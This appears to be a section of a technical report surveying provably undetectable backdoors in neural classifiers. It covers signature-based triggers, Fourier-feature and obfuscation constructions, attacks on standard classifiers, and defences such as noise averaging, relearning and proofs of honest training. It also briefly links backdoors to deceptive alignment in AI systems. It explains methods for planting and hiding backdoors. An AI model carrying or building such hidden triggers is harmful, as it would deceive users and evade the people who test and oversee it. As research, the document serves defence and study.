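
A white-box test uses the model's full weights and code. It still can't find a triggered input, because the model contains only the public key, but it may well find the part of the network that checks signatures. A user could then know that the model has a backdoor but be unable to trigger it.

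### Why triggered pictures don't help a copycat

About 20 triggered pictures would be enough to work out the 36-digit kitten trigger. With a signature-based backdoor, no practical number of triggered pictures would help someone copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They define it by comparing two people who have the backdoored model, one of whom can also have the trigger added to any picture on request. The backdoor is non-replicable if that person is no better than the other at producing new pairs of similar inputs that get different answers.

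The definition has to compare the two people because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which both might find. It also rules out a trick in which someone takes an old triggered picture, slightly alters the supposed original, and presents the pair as new.

Both guarantees hold if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them.

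Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The new network holds three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. Altering one weight affects at most one copy and never changes the vote, so training finds no adjustment that reduces the loss. However, a user who noticed that training had no effect at all would have good reason to be suspicious.

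### Hiding from somebody who can read the weights

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve. It requires that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one even with every weight in view. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a training method from 2007. The method uses a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the final weights. With two labels, +1 and −1, the classifier is

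h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers, gᵢ · x multiplies them by the input values and adds up the products, bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is a trained weight.

A dishonest trainer follows this method exactly but draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. For a secret list s, every gᵢ · s is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to the input therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. Since

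cos(θ + π) = −cos θ,

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the label.

Anyone who knew s could confirm the tampering immediately, but to anyone else the lists look like ordinary random numbers. If we think of each list as a point in space, untampered lists form a round cloud, while tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only from the right direction, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

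The proof shows that telling the two clouds apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. The proof assumes that at least one of two such problems is too hard even for a quantum computer. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on closely related assumptions, so a method that disproved this assumption would have consequences well beyond machine learning.

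The result doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, a category that includes almost all modern image classifiers. The backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone with one triggered input and its original can subtract the original from the triggered input to get s, then add s to any other input.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Somebody without the secret can efficiently outperform the attacker at creating adversarial examples for this network. So although the theorem guarantees that nobody can detect the tampering, the tampering may give the attacker no special power.

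Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a more common type of random one-layer network, whose units replace negative totals with zero. The construction's security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of lists of random numbers varies slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. Researchers believe this is hard because it is connected to another well-studied problem, finding a hidden group of people who all know each other in a large random social network.

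### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction to one layer but adds a different restriction. It starts from an idea very close to the kitten trigger, in which the lowest bits of the input hold a password and the label the attacker wants. The simple version of this idea is as easy to find and copy as the checksum trigger.

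Their solution is obfuscation, which turns a program into another that does the same job but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can determine which of them produced a given obfuscated version. A clean network and a backdoored one give different outputs when the trigger is present, so the theorem assumes that both indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Under these assumptions, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination the 2022 paper had left as an open question.

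The theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored network with an obfuscated clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that an honest company might obfuscate its network to protect trade secrets or private training data. But their construction is purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. People who download image classifiers today expect ordinary weights, so an obfuscated network would stand out at once, even though nobody could tell whether it had a backdoor.

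### Standard image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 deal with the networks that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present Sparse Backdoor, an attack that changes the final layers of a classifier somebody else has trained. They prove that if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient white-box test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean reference model with more than an advantage over guessing that shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider.

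The reference model is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. It is harmless, so a detector that flagged it would be raising a false alarm. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noise hardly affects the model's answers. In their tests, the original and the reference agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, depending on the network and the image collection.

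Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy weights no longer resemble those that training naturally produces. This seems right, because the theorem doesn't rule out a test that separates the backdoored model from the untouched original. But such a test might react only to the noise, and it would then also flag harmless models with noisy weights.

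In experiments on CIFAR-10, the original and noisy reference versions of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, were both 86.8% accurate, but the backdoored version was only 78.3% accurate. Measuring accuracy would usually be enough to tell the reference and backdoored versions apart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow without limit, but the theorem offers little assurance for a network of this size. The drop was much smaller for a vision transformer, from 97.5% to 97.3%. In either case, a user who had never seen the original might not know what accuracy to expect.

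The trigger in these tests could shift each colour value by up to 24 levels, far more than the kitten trigger does. It worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures and on 61% to 75% of traffic signs. The proof covers only the weights, so a defender could still notice something odd in a triggered picture.

The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens an internal direction that the classifier already needs, such as the one that separates ships from trucks, instead of adding a foreign one. They conjecture that a tester who sees only the finished weights can't tell a planted feature from a learned one. Proving this would probably require a mathematical description of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which nobody has. They also assume that the tester has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

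Their results show that a backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example, because the trigger may also fool a clean model. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the backdoored model classify 93% of ships as trucks, but it also fooled the clean model 33% of the time. The backdoor added almost nothing on a vision transformer, where a trigger for misclassifying cars as trucks worked 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it.

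### A backdoor that no amount of computing can reveal

The guarantees described so far hold only against efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger, statistical kind of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power, because the clean and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution.

The theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

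- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as colour values are.

The distance between the two distributions is then roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For an image with 150,528 values and a first layer that reduces them to 100, this is about 0.026. If the true distance were 0.026, the best possible test would distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one about 51% of the time. The paper describes an efficient test that nearly achieves this small advantage over chance.

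This backdoor makes the network give unusually similar outputs for inputs that are far apart, whereas the kitten trigger flips a label with a tiny change. The attacker has a secret pattern that moves every input value up or down by one, and the network hardly responds to it. If the pattern were added once to the kitten photograph, a person would find it difficult to see. Adding it 50 times would make the picture visibly noisy, but the output would still barely change. An attacker might use this to create false matches or to stop a system from detecting a change.

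If standard lattice assumptions hold, no one can feasibly produce such pairs without the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a company proves that it trained the model by revealing that it knows such a pattern.

### What "undetectable" covers

The word has a different meaning in each of these papers:

| Result | Which tests fail | Which models | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
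| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Efficient black-box tests | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Efficient white-box tests | One random hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Efficient white-box tests | Networks that honest trainers also obfuscate | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
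| Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient white-box tests, as layers become wider | Standard classifiers, compared with a noisy reference | Sparse PCA is hard, and the noise doesn't change the answers |
| Eggen and colleagues | Practical white-box tests, by conjecture | Standard classifiers, with no clean model to compare | The conjecture itself |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All white-box tests, apart from a small advantage | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from using the backdoor |

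No row in the table combines white-box undetectability, an ordinary trained network and a proof that the backdoor stays hidden when the model is compared with the original. The theorems are also about tests of the model, so they don't cover a defender who compares the model's answer on a suspicious picture with an independent classifier's, or who finds the attacker's notes.

The kitten backdoor described in this report has none of the white-box guarantees, because its 36-digit test is in readable code. Replacing the test with a signature check would protect the backdoor against black-box testing and copying, but someone reading the code could still find the check.

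### Averaging over noisy copies

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each value (here σ no longer stands for a signature), the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − x′‖,

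where e is about 2.718 and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two inputs that are close compared with σ must therefore get similar answers. This holds for any model whose answers lie between −1 and 1, however maliciously somebody designed it.

The kitten trigger changes 18 values by one level each, a distance of √18, or about 4.2. To keep the answer from moving by more than 0.5, the bound requires noise with a σ of about 33 levels, which would make the photograph very grainy. Far weaker noise would break the kitten trigger, but the bound has to cover every possible backdoor with a trigger of that size, including much less fragile ones.

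The averaged model must also remain accurate. Its average error grows by at most

2 × L × σ × √d,

where d is the number of input values and L measures how quickly the true answer can change as the input changes. This part needs a smoothness condition. The true answer must change gradually, and the proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, which photographs are not. With σ at 33 and d at 150,528, keeping the added error below 0.1 would require L to be less than about 0.000004 per level. It's doubtful that anyone could establish this for photographs of kittens and lions. But users don't have to rely on the formula, since they can add the noise and measure the accuracy themselves.

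The defender also has to guess how large the trigger is. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level σ can prepare a larger or more robust trigger, and that removing it might take so much noise that the model becomes useless.

### Removal without detection

Two years later, some of the same researchers proved that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor with only black-box access to the model (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). The conditions apply to the true labels, which are facts about the world, and not to the model, which an attacker may have designed.

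Some defences draw on random self-reducibility, which means that a function's value at one input can be computed from its values at several random inputs. Suppose the true rule is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A user who wants f(x) can choose a random r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. With a suitable choice of r, each of these inputs looks random on its own, so neither is likely to contain a trigger even if x does. The user gets the right value from a model that might have given the wrong one if run directly on x.

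This works only because linear rules have a convenient structure. The paper covers labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and another mathematically well-behaved class. No known formula of this kind connects the label of a kitten photograph to the labels of random pictures. Choudhary and colleagues still see removing backdoors without detecting them as the most promising direction, because their own result suggests that detection has hard limits.

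### Proofs of honest training

Another option is to require the trainer to prove that they trained the model honestly. Cryptographers have methods that let one computer prove to another that it carried out a long calculation correctly, and checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. In principle, a user could specify the data and the training procedure and reject any model without a valid proof.

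This would not stop the Fourier-feature backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the random numbers need protection too. The user could supply them, the trainer could prove that they were properly random, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. It also helps only a user who knows exactly how to train the model and is renting computing power. Someone who hires a company for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. A proof about training also wouldn't cover the program around the finished model, which could contain the kitten test.

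### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The defender gets one more chance to detect the backdoor when the attacker uses the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) models this situation as a game between the attacker and the defender.

In the game, the attacker starts with a function from a known class and receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must produce another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of random inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

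If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. A very flexible class lets the attacker change one answer without leaving other signs.

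A defender can learn the function again from scratch. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on those labels, and compares the two functions' outputs on each incoming input. The random inputs almost never trigger the backdoor, so the new function doesn't learn it. So if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions that the suspect function belongs to, an efficient defence exists.

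However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size, under assumptions similar to those of Kalavasis and colleagues. Detection is possible in principle if ε is small enough, but computationally infeasible. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are an intermediate case. They have an efficient defence when the inputs are random digits, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees. The researchers use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training but pursues other aims when it has the opportunity.

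A user could try the relearning strategy on the kitten model by having it label 50,000 ordinary photographs and training a new classifier on those labels. The photographs would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the new classifier would probably still call the altered photograph a kitten. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker chose the trigger rather than receiving it at random. Ordinary mistakes would also cause false alarms, as they do with any second classifier. But the strategy requires neither trusted labels nor access to the code.
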